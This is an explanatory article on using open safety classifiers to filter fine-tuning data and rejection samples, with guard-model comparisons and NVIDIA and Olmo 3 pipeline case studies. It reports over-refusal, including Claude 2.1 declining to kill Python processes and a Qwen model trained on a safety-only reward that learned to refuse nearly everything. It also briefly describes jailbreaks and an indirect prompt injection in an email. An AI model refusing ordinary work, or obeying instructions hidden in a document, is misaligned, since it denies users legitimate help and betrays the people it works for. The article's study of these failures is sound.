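# Filtering fine-tuning data and rejection samples with open safety classifiers

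## Where safety filters enter the training of a language model

Safety filtering of fine-tuning data means running a classifier over the training examples and leaving out those it flags as harmful. The classifier is usually a guard model, which is a language model, often a small one, fine-tuned to label a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe under a written list of harm categories, such as violence, self-harm or fraud. Open guard models, which anyone can download, include Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A developer who can't afford to pay people to read a million training examples can use one of these models to label them.

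### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Meta pretrained Llama 2, an old but unusually well documented model, on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more questions like it.

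Everything after that is post-training, which makes the model follow instructions and behave acceptably. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For pairs of a prompt xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, training lowers the sum of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), which is large when the model assigns the answers low probability. Touvron and colleagues computed this loss only over the answer tokens. This matters for filtering because it means a harmful request does not by itself make a training example harmful. A request for a bomb recipe trains the model to refuse if the answer is a refusal, and to comply if the answer is the recipe.

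Many developers then train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes two common ways to use such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer can still be unsafe. In the safety comparisons that people made for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs.

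In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model or a program that checks a sum or runs code scores them. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, stresses that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". A model that never refuses therefore needs refusals in its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning can reward them.

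In practice, developers arrange these stages differently. *What Broke & Why* notes that those working on reasoning and agents often leave out preference training altogether. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers trained a second copy of their pretrained model on safety alone, with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distilled that copy and a more capable one into a single model. They had also filtered sexual and other unsuitable content out of the pretraining corpus. Pretraining filters act on raw text before the model has learned anything, while fine-tuning filters act on prompts with answers, so a finding about filtered pretraining data may not hold for filtered fine-tuning data.

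### Where the examples come from, and why they need checking

People wrote much of the early fine-tuning data. For Llama 2, hired annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers, and Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 pairs. It stopped partly because, in a check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's own answers were often comparable to the handwritten ones.

User logs are another source, and they show what people actually ask for, including inappropriate requests. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) took some of the prompts in its guard model's training data from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots.

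Most SFT answers now come from other models because, in Lambert's judgment, strong models write better answers than most people can supply in bulk. His example is Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024 with about a million SFT examples, most of them synthetic and many from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe output, so the Qwen team used models that had only been pretrained to generate unsafe answers for training its guard. But how often safety-trained models answer unsafely depends heavily on the prompts. On 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised harmful requests, the team found that its Qwen3-4B model answered safely only 47.5% of the time according to one judge model and 64.7% according to another.

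Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had safety-trained models write safety-related requests and then answer them. Typically, less than 10% of the answers were unsafe. In one case, Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid description of a murder scene, supposedly for a crime novel, and then agreed to provide it. Fang and colleagues count this as a failure of safety training, but many novelists would disagree. Such disagreements arise wherever a guard model is used to sort answers.

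Three things help explain why a safety-trained model still gives harmful answers. First, a language model samples its words at random from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. The Qwen team sampled eight answers to each of a large set of harmful prompts and discarded every case where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe; with the model's reasoning mode on, 13,700 samples remained. Second, training for helpfulness can conflict with safety. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model that complies with a harmful request often has the knowledge to recognize the harm, but its training to follow instructions masks that knowledge. Their method, which tells the model that the prompt is harmful and then collects its refusals, relies on this hypothesis with some success. Third, further fine-tuning can weaken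 safety training. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on school mathematics problems, its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak (the share of answers to the test prompts that a judge labels harmful) rose from 10.5% to 22.9%. A model adapted to another task may therefore generate less safe training data than its original developers intended.

### Terms for the filter and its mistakes

A guard model receives a prompt, or a prompt with an answer, and returns a label. If the prompt asks for help with credit-card fraud, the guard should return "unsafe" when the answer explains how to do it and "safe" when the answer is a refusal. Some guards also return other information, such as a harm category or a separate label for whether the answer is a refusal.

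The guard makes two kinds of mistake. A false negative is an unsafe example that the guard labels safe, such as a working recipe for a poison that reads like a scene from a short story, so it stays in the training data. A false positive is a safe example that the guard labels unsafe, so it is removed. For instance, the guard might flag a clinic's plain explanation of emergency contraception as sexual content. A benign sensitive example is a text like the clinic's, which is harmless but covers a subject that often appears in harmful text.

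Over-refusal is a fault in the trained model rather than in the filter: the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert records a 2023 case in which a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server, a routine task, and the model apologised and declined to recommend harming processes. Rao and colleagues use nearly the same example to show that labelling responses for harm cannot detect over-refusal. The needless refusal and the correct answer are both harmless, so a guard that checks only for harm passes both, and a filter built on it keeps needless refusals in the data.

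In rejection sampling, a developer draws several answers to a prompt and trains only on those that pass a test. If the developer draws eight answers to a question about stolen cards and the guard passes five, only those five go into the training data. The acceptance rate, written α, is the probability that an answer drawn for a given prompt passes the guard. In this example, a rough estimate of α is 5/8.

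Older descriptions use "rejection sampling" to mean ranking answers rather than passing or failing each one. Touvron and colleagues scored each answer with a reward model and kept the best one for each prompt. Ranking keeps an answer even if every candidate is bad, whereas a pass-or-fail test can reject them all and so remove the prompt from the training set. This is most likely to happen with the prompts the model handles worst.

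### Two places to filter

A developer can run the guard over a finished dataset, where each example usually has a single answer, and delete the examples it flags. The builders of Apertus, an open Swiss model, did something close to this. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), they needed an automated classifier to label the whole SFT dataset, and had volunteers label a representative part by hand so that they could compare and calibrate the candidates. Some filters of this kind don't use a guard model. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example in two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, by how much it is likely to erode the model's safety, then drops the worst 20%. This removes a fifth of the data however clean the data is, whereas a guard model removes only what it flags.

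A safety classifier can also screen newly generated answers before they enter the training data. For its Nemotron 3 Nano model, NVIDIA put unsafe prompts inside templates that steer the answering model towards a suitable reply, such as suicide-prevention resources for a prompt about self-harm, and then ran the answers through a content-safety classifier (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). Lee and colleagues do much the same with Llama Guard 3, but they then train the same model that wrote the answers.

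Both routes end in an ordinary SFT dataset, and both leave flagged answers out of training. If a newly generated sample is flagged, the developer can use some more computing time to generate another, with the same instructions or different ones. A finished dataset has no alternative answer to draw on, so removing a flagged example also removes its prompt unless someone writes a replacement answer.

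### Blocking answers and supplying rewards

Developers use the same guard models for two other jobs, and results from one job say little about another.

Blocking is the more familiar use of a guard. The guard checks users' messages and the model's answers in a deployed chatbot, and stops whatever it labels unsafe. Many guards were built for this purpose. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a fast mode for use as a front-line filter where delay matters, and one version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token as it appears. Rao and colleagues cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from 79.8% to 2.4% by adding WildGuard to the interface. Blocking does not change the model itself, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model without the guard gets the original behaviour. Any effect of filtered training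 data is in the weights, so it remains when the model is downloaded.

A guard can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. An unsafe answer then gets a low score instead of being discarded, and the update makes similar answers less likely, so the model learns from its bad attempts as well as its good ones. A filter judges a fixed dataset once, but a guard used as a reward keeps scoring new answers as the model changes, so training continually pushes the model towards answers the guard labels safe, including those it mislabels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how such a reward can lead to excessive refusals. The Qwen team gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 when the guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With reasoning switched off, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate also rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because a model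 can earn a reward based only on safety by refusing nearly everything. A second reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the refusal rate down to 5.3%, with 86.5% of answers safe.

Rejection sampling is a borderline case between data filtering and reinforcement learning, and Touvron and colleagues list it among their reinforcement learning methods. Within a single round, though, it works as a filter. One frozen version of the model generates all the samples, the safety classifier sorts them, and supervised fine-tuning uses only those that pass.

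Developers can also use the guard's verdicts to build a preference dataset. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, samples three answers to each harmful prompt. When these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, it pairs the refusal, as the preferred answer, with the unsafe answer that a filter would discard.

### Two possible costs

If filtering removes all harmful requests, or all unsafe answers labelled as unsafe, the model may be less able to recognise them later or respond to them sensibly. This could happen even if the classifier makes no mistakes, because the model may need some of the examples that the developer meant to remove.

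The other drawback is that the guard's false positives remove harmless examples. A guard probably makes this mistake more often with questions about sexual health, drug use, violence or a minority identity than with questions about gardening. If enough of those examples are removed, the model gets less practice at answering people who ask such questions in good faith.

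## How a guard model decides what to keep

### From a training example to a verdict

Most open guard models are language models that are prompted to label a conversation in a fixed format. The prompt in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, a numbered list of harm categories with notes on what each one forbids, the conversation itself, and the format of the reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message should be labeled "safe", and the assistant's should be labeled "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning.

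To produce the label, the guard computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Inan and colleagues chose the words "safe" and "unsafe" partly because each is a single token for their model, so the first token of the reply settles the matter. If z(safe) and z(unsafe) are the two logits, and we ignore every other token, the probability of "safe" is

p(safe) = exp(z(safe)) / [exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe))] = σ(z(safe) − z(unsafe)),

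where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the logits matters. Logits of 4.0 and 2.5 give a gap of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82.

The developer then picks a threshold τ and keeps the example if p(safe) is at least τ. A threshold of 0.5 means accepting whichever word is more likely, which keeps our example. A threshold of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.2, which our example doesn't reach, so the developer discards it.

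Other guards use slightly different methods. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes Google's guard, which answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a policy. Its formula has two extra settings that can pull the probability towards 0.5, but the team switched both off in the published tests, which leaves the plain sigmoid. IBM's guard also answers "Yes" or "No". In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) take the 20 most likely tokens, add up the probabilities of all the variants of each word, such as "yes" and "Yes", and compare the totals.

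A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the example is safe. In *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark of 19 guards, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) see no clear evidence that token probabilities can be read this way, and they used only the guards' final labels. To choose a sensible threshold, a developer therefore needs a hand-labelled sample of the training data and a count of the guard's mistakes on it at several settings.

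### Filtering on prompts and filtering on answers

The same guard can classify either side of a conversation, so the developer has to decide which label to filter by. The table shows how this choice affects four kinds of example.

| Example | Filter on prompts | Filter on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help: a question about baking bread, with a recipe | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Refusal of a harmful request: a plea for help with card fraud, declined | Removes it | Keeps it |
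| Compliance with a harmful request: the same plea, with instructions | Removes it | Removes it |
| Helpful answer on a sensitive subject: a question about drinking while on sedatives, with an accurate warning | Keeps it, unless the guard wrongly flags the question | Keeps it, unless the guard wrongly flags the answer |

A filter that classifies only prompts deletes refusals of harmful requests along with harmful responses, such as instructions for fraud. Deleting the refusals is a mistake because they teach the model to decline. If a dataset contains 2,000 harmful requests and annotators refused every one, a perfectly accurate prompt filter deletes all 2,000 refusals without making the data any safer.

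Filtering by prompt label also misses harmful answers to harmless questions, which can be fairly common. In the 13,997 conversations that Meta's red team labelled for Llama Guard, 6,769 prompts and 7,447 answers were unsafe, so at least 678 unsafe answers followed prompts that the team considered safe. Prompt labels are still useful for finding harmful requests that need a better answer, but they are a poor basis for deleting examples.

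A guard that filters answers still needs to see the prompt. "Two tablets, then wait an hour" could be advice about a headache or about drugging someone. But an alarming prompt can also lead the guard to flag a harmless answer. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a fixed rule that labels an answer safe whenever the guard detects a refusal, regardless of its other outputs. This protects refusals from deletion, but it would presumably also protect an answer that opens with an apology and then complies, if the guard mistook it for a refusal.

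### What the open guards return

The two current versions of Llama Guard return the least information. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model page, the third version, which covers eight languages, writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any violated categories from a standard hazard list by MLCommons, an industry consortium. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes the same output for the fourth version, which also accepts images.

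WildGuard gives separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, so a developer filtering data can treat a refusal of a harmful request differently from a refusal of a harmless one. Qwen3Guard also labels refusals, and it has a middle label, "controversial", for content that is harmful only in some contexts or under some rules. The developer can count controversial examples as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

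ShieldGemma checks one type of harm at a time. To screen for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous advice, the developer runs it four times and takes the highest probability of a violation. Granite Guardian can also check for a single risk, but its general "harm" setting covers all four.

The newest guards label content according to a policy that the developer writes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two open-weight models that reason about such a policy before they label the content, with low, medium or high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them where the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, where developers lack examples to train one, or where good labels matter more than speed. Classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, as TechInformed reported from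 OpenAI's account. NVIDIA has a smaller guard, with 4 billion parameters, which *PAM* (2025) describes as fine-tuned to enforce custom policies.

Reasoning makes the threshold harder to use. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and found its scores clustered so close to 1 that the threshold was within 0.00000001 of 1. Some verdicts changed between runs, so the researchers ran the guard three times and took the majority. The scores likely cluster because the reasoning has already settled the verdict, leaving little uncertainty in the probability of the final token. With such a guard, rewriting the policy is probably a better way to make the filter stricter than moving the threshold.

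In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) found that written reasoning helps a guard model mainly on custom policies it has not seen in training. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on WildGuard's data with and without reasoning, then measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe examples that the guard flags). Reasoning raised F1 from 84.5 to 87.8 out of 100 on custom policies, but only from 83.2 to 84.1 on standard safety tests. A single sentence of reasoning, about 15 tokens, did as well on the standard tests as traces of about 300 tokens, but lost most of the gain on custom policies. A developer who accepts a guard's built-in categories therefore has little reason to generate long reasoning for a million examples.

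*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately most of the guards label answers, the task that matters most here, using the same text benchmarks for each. The last column gives their average F1.

| Guard | What it returns | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 60.0 |
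| ShieldGemma, 27B | Yes or No for one harm type | 60.3 |
| WildGuard, 7B | Prompt harm, answer harm, refusal | 74.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3, 8B | Safe or unsafe for prompt and answer, with categories | 72.9 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Verdict under a supplied policy, with reasoning | 71.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with category and refusal | 78.8 strict, 76.3 loose |
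| Granite Guardian 3.0, 8B | Yes or No for a chosen risk, with probability | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B and 120B | Verdict under a supplied policy, with reasoning | Not tested |

Newer or larger guards are not reliably better. Llama Guard 4 scores slightly below Llama Guard 3, and ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scores no higher than WildGuard, with 7 billion. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives higher scores than this table for every guard that appears in both (83.9 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 79.9 for WildGuard, 70.7 for Llama Guard 3), though Qwen3Guard's average there uses its better mode on each benchmark. The same guards lead in both sources, and I would trust that more than any single score.

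Zhu and colleagues didn't test Granite Guardian. In IBM's own tests, Padhi and colleagues measured an F1 of 75.8 for the 8B version on pooled prompts and answers, against 71.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 43.8 for the largest ShieldGemma. The comparison is unfair to ShieldGemma because they ran it with only its "dangerous content" policy, even on hateful or sexual material. Kang and colleagues tested two other Granite Guardian models, and the 3B one had the highest F1 of their 19 guards on finance, law and education.

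Speed also matters on a large dataset. Zaratiana and colleagues' guard has 0.3 billion parameters and scores all its labels at once instead of writing them out. On one A100 GPU it processed 253 examples a second, against 19 for Qwen3Guard 8B. At those rates, a million examples would take about an hour with the smaller guard and about 15 hours with Qwen3Guard. The smaller guard's average F1 on answers was only 1.4 points lower, but on XSTest, a benchmark full of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it scored 74.3 and Qwen3Guard 92.1. The XSTest gap is more worrying than the difference in average F1 for a filter that will mostly see harmless data.

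### Cost models

Some classifiers return a number instead of a label. The best-known open ones come from Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023. Their cost model gives each pair of prompt x and answer y a cost C(x, y), which should be positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

The model learns from people's judgements about pairs of answers. For each pair, the training loss includes −log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)), where C(x, y) is the cost the model gives to answer y for prompt x, and y₁ is the answer people judged more harmful. This term shrinks as the cost of y₁ rises relative to that of y₂. The loss also includes −log σ(s · C(x, y)) for each answer, with s = 1 for a harmful answer and s = −1 for a harmless one. This term pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below zero.

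A filter can drop every answer with a cost above zero, or use a different threshold. An ordinary guard can be used in much the same way, since the gap between its two logits is also a number with zero as its natural dividing line. But a cost model is trained on comparisons, so it has some basis for ranking a mildly rude answer below a bomb recipe. A guard trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels is taught to put both in the same class, and its scores may reflect how easy the harm is to recognise more than how bad it is.

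### Why most of the removed examples can be harmless

Suppose a guard model filters a dataset of 100,000 examples, 1% of them unsafe. If it catches 90% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones, it removes 900 of the 1,000 unsafe examples and 2,970 of the 99,000 safe ones. The other 100 unsafe examples stay in the data, and 77% of the 3,870 removed examples are safe.

The guard performs reasonably well, cutting the unsafe share of the data from 1% to about 0.1% while losing only 3% of the safe examples. But there are 99 safe examples for each unsafe one, so even a small error rate on the safe ones produces many errors. At this catch rate, most of what the guard removes would be unsafe only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.9% of safe examples.

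This problem is harder to see on benchmarks because they contain much more harmful material. The same guard has an F1 of 37 on the 1% dataset, but on a test set that is half unsafe its F1 would be 93, well above every guard in the table, and 97% of the examples it flagged would be unsafe.

A rough calculation from published test results leads to a similar conclusion. In Padhi and colleagues' pooled tests, where about 40% of the items were harmful, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 61% and a precision of 86%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless items. The figure for Granite Guardian is about 14%. At 7%, a filter on the dataset above would remove about 6,900 safe examples to catch about 610 unsafe ones. The false-positive rate should be lower on real instruction data, which has many more plainly harmless items, such as bread recipes, and fewer borderline cases than a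 safety benchmark. Still, a low share of unsafe answers is realistic even for data about harm. When IBM's team ran an early version of Granite Guardian on conversations from a public dataset on harmlessness, it flagged only 409 of 11,000 answers.

Moving the threshold to keep fewer unsafe examples also discards more safe ones. The rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical of a classifier whose scores for safe and unsafe examples overlap.

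| Threshold | Unsafe caught | Safe wrongly flagged | Total removed | Safe share of removed | Unsafe left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 0.5% | 1,195 | 41% | 300 |
| Middle | 90% | 3% | 3,870 | 77% | 100 |
| Strict | 97% | 12% | 12,850 | 92% | 30 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting removes about 12 safe examples for each extra unsafe one caught, and moving from middle to strict removes about 127 for each one. Whether the strict setting is worth using depends on how much damage the last few unsafe examples would do and on which safe examples it removes, since the wrong flags are likely to cluster on sensitive subjects.

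Adding reasons to flag an example has a similar effect to raising the threshold. Zaratiana and colleagues tried marking an answer unsafe whenever their guard assigned it a harm category, even if its main verdict was "safe". F1 rose by 2.1 points on HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks, and fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three other benchmarks, leaving the average unchanged.

### When guards follow different rules

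Whether an example counts as "unsafe" depends partly on how the word is defined. Guard developers define it differently, which causes much of the disagreement between their models.

Two guard models can both apply their rules correctly and still disagree about which replies to keep. Under Llama Guard's original rules, a reply to someone who says they want to hurt themselves is inappropriate if it doesn't link to suitable health resources, "even if entirely supportive". Qwen3Guard's category covers content that advocates self-harm, encourages it or gives methods. A filter using Llama Guard would therefore delete a sympathetic reply without a link to health resources, while one using Qwen3Guard would keep it.

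Qwen3Guard has a political category that covers false information about governments, historical events and public figures. On the Qwen team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive answers, its 8B model scored an F1 of 90.4, while WildGuard scored 17.7. I think the gap is mostly due to the test following Qwen's rules, not to a difference in the models' general ability. A developer who filters data with Qwen3Guard also adopts those rules.

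To look for such gaps systematically, Kang and colleagues collected over 150 policy documents from fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity, then had weakly safeguarded models write examples that broke particular rules, along with harmless counterparts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 70% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but only 7.5% of those about code generation. WildGuard caught 86% and 50%, respectively. A guard's average score is therefore little help to a developer whose data is mostly code. On examples based on GDPR, the European data-protection law, recall fell from 60% for Llama Guard 2 to 25% for Llama Guard 3 and 3% for Llama Guard 4.

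Developers can adjust some guards by editing their list of categories. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to apply only the categories listed in its prompt by taking unsafe examples, deleting the violated category from the prompt and changing the label to "safe". A developer who wants to keep frank medical discussion of drugs could in principle remove or rewrite the category that covers drugs. Guards without this training adapt less well. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests on custom policies, WildGuard's F1 was only 68.8.

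To find disputed cases for Qwen3Guard's middle label, the team trained strict and lenient versions of the guard on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then marked as controversial whatever the two versions labeled differently. The choice between strict and loose mode matters a great deal for prompts. On the Aegis prompt benchmark, the 8B model's F1 was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode; on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, it was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On answers, the two modes were never more than about 6 points apart in English. The Qwen team's explanation is that some benchmark builders let a borderline prompt through and trust the model to answer it well, while others want to block it. There is less room for disagreement once the answer is available, which is one more reason to filter on answers.

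People can still disagree about labels when there is less to argue about. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in WildGuard's test set and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful. No guard can match everyone's labels when the labellers differ this much.

### Long reasoning traces

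Many training examples now include a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. A model trained on the trace learns to reproduce its contents, so the trace needs checking as well as the answer. For example, a trace might contain instructions for making a nerve agent even though the final answer refuses to give them.

The opposite case, a good trace about a suspicious request, is harder to judge. The trace may spell out what the user could be planning and how the answer might be misused before settling on a safe reply. A guard that flags alarming passages will cause the filter to delete this example of careful thinking about harm.

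Reasoning traces are difficult for some guards. The Qwen team collected traces and answers from reasoning models and had people label them. On this test, WildGuard's F1 was 71.4, well below its average of 79.9 across all the answer tests, and Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3, compared with its average of 67.5. Llama Guard 3 did no worse than usual, at 72.0. Qwen3Guard 8B reached 84.0 in strict mode, and it seems to have helped that its training data included traces from several reasoning models.

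A long trace can also exceed the length a guard was trained to handle. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, and Google trained ShieldGemma on up to about 8,000. The developer can split the trace and score each piece, but a piece that describes a poison may be missing the later sentence in which the model decides not to explain how to make the poison.

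## How open post-training pipelines use the filter

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA has described how it made the safety data for three of its open Nemotron models. Each time, its developers collected harmful prompts, steered a model towards safe answers, and then ran a safety classifier over the answers.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes the simplest use of the filter. The developers took harmful and benign prompts from four public datasets: Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, Gretel's safety alignment data, HarmfulTasks and RedTeam2K. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open reasoning model, wrote the answers. The developers used prompting to keep the answers safe, then checked them with guard models. They don't quote the prompts or name the guard models.

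*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses the same four sources. It takes prompts about harmful content from the first two and common jailbreaks from the other two, then adds safe prompts for balance. It wraps the unsafe prompts in steering templates, such as the one about suicide prevention, and presumably removes the templates before training. Otherwise the new model would learn to answer safely only when a template was present, and real users don't supply one.

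For Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model, NVIDIA kept the core prompts and wrote new ones designed to provoke needless refusals, demographic bias and the copying of copyrighted text. It also added more kinds of jailbreak, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads.

In a bigger change, the developers chose the kind of answer before generating it. Several small classifiers checked each prompt for signs of self-harm risk, hostility towards a demographic group, or hidden instructions. The developers combined these predictions with the prompt's existing labels to assign a response type. The model might offer supportive resources such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of the request and ignore the rest. For instance, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to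 forward their passwords, the model should give only the summary.

These prompt classifiers only help to choose the type of answer and don't delete anything.

Next, for each example, NVIDIA generated a short reasoning trace about why the request might be unsafe and what limits the answer should respect, and then an answer based on that trace. Finally, a content-moderation classifier removed responses it flagged as unsafe. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether it also ran this classifier on the traces. If it did, the classifier may have removed some good examples of reasoning about harm.

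NVIDIA also used a classifier to build preference pairs for the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Nano. The answers came from five open models. For a harmful prompt, the developers paired a preferred safe answer with a rejected harmful one. They obtained the harmful answers either with jailbreak templates or by asking directly and using the classifier to pick out the harmful replies. For a safe prompt, they preferred an ordinary answer that passed the classifier and rejected a needless refusal generated with a refusal template.

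A false positive can do more damage in these preference pairs than in a filter. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer in the SFT data, the model doesn't train on it. In the preference data, the same answer can become the rejected half of a pair, which teaches the reward model to score such answers low.

### Why the filter comes last

The classifier judges answers, so it is of little use until a model has written them. The developer could skip the steering and rely on the classifier to discard bad answers, but this would be much less effective.

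Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmful prompts and a guard that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. Assume that 55% of the answers are safe without steering, which is within the range the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives for Qwen3-4B on WildJailbreak. Assume that 98% are safe with steering, which is an invented figure.

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
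| Unsafe answers before filtering | 4,500 | 200 |
| Answers the guard removes | 4,215 | 474 |
| Safe share of the removed answers | 4% | 62% |
| Answers left | 5,785 | 9,526 |
| Unsafe share of the answers left | 7.8% | 0.2% |

In this example, steering reduces unsafe data more than the filter does. Steered data with no filter would be 2% unsafe, while filtered data without steering is still 7.8% unsafe. Steering also keeps thousands of prompts that would otherwise lose their only answer, and these are the ones where the model most needs a good example. Lee and colleagues use the same order in ThinkSafe.

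The final filter still has several kinds of failure to catch:

- The answering model will sometimes comply by chance, despite the template.
- A jailbreak prompt contains instructions of its own, which may win out over those in the template.
- A model told to answer only the harmless part of a request may go on to answer the rest, and a refusal with an explanation may explain too much.
- Safe prompts can also get unsafe answers, and the developer may not have steered those at all.

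The filter will usually miss other failures, such as needless refusals. Many guards will pass a curt refusal to someone who mentions suicide, even though the developer wanted the response to give a helpline. A guard is also unlikely to detect a wrong phone number for the helpline. NVIDIA tries to prevent some of these mistakes before filtering, by choosing the type of response in advance and including prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals.

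Most of the answers the guard removes from the steered data are safe, but the loss is small, at 294 out of 10,000. It could still matter if the guard mostly flags one kind of answer, such as supportive replies about self-harm.

The full dataset may go through more processing after the safety classifier has run. NVIDIA put the data from every domain through general filters for malformed examples and repetitive reasoning. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA also removed the reasoning trace from a random 10% of samples and cut 3% of traces short. Cutting a trace short can't add harmful text, but it could remove the sentence in which the model decides to refuse.

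### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had already made WildGuard, a safety classifier, but *Olmo 3* (2025) doesn't include one among the filters for its safety data.

For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the developers reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3. These come from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix (the dataset behind WildGuard) and CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline for various reasons. DeepSeek R1 wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each prompt, and the developers don't mention giving it any special safety instructions. This produced about 90,000 safety examples, 4% of the 2.27 million examples in the 7B model's SFT data.

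The developers then removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other AI developers or too much Chinese text. These filters were not designed to detect harmful answers, and they removed 2.2% of the CoCoNot examples, 1.2% of those from WildGuardMix and 0.8% of those from WildJailbreak.

This may have let a fair number of harmful answers through. In the Olmo team's tests, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 refused only 4.5% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set. If R1 was similarly compliant, many of its answers to the harmful training prompts were unsafe. After SFT, Olmo 3 Think 7B refused 23.4% of the same test prompts, while the version without reasoning, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, refused 80.9%.

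The difference is consistent with Think having learned to comply from R1's answers, but doesn't prove it. The two models' training data also differed in many other ways, and Instruct had extra training because it started from the Think SFT model. Running WildGuard over R1's answers to find out how many were harmful would take little compute.

The developers removed WildChat prompts and responses that were tagged as unsafe in the dataset's metadata. These tags probably come from OpenAI's automatic moderation tool and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, because the public version of WildChat includes the output of both for every turn.

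The filtering step that includes this check removed 14.6% of the WildChat examples inherited from Tülu 3 and 48.1% of the newly added ones, about 44,000 in total. The developers don't report how many of these were removed because of safety tags, so the percentages are upper limits on the share removed for that reason.

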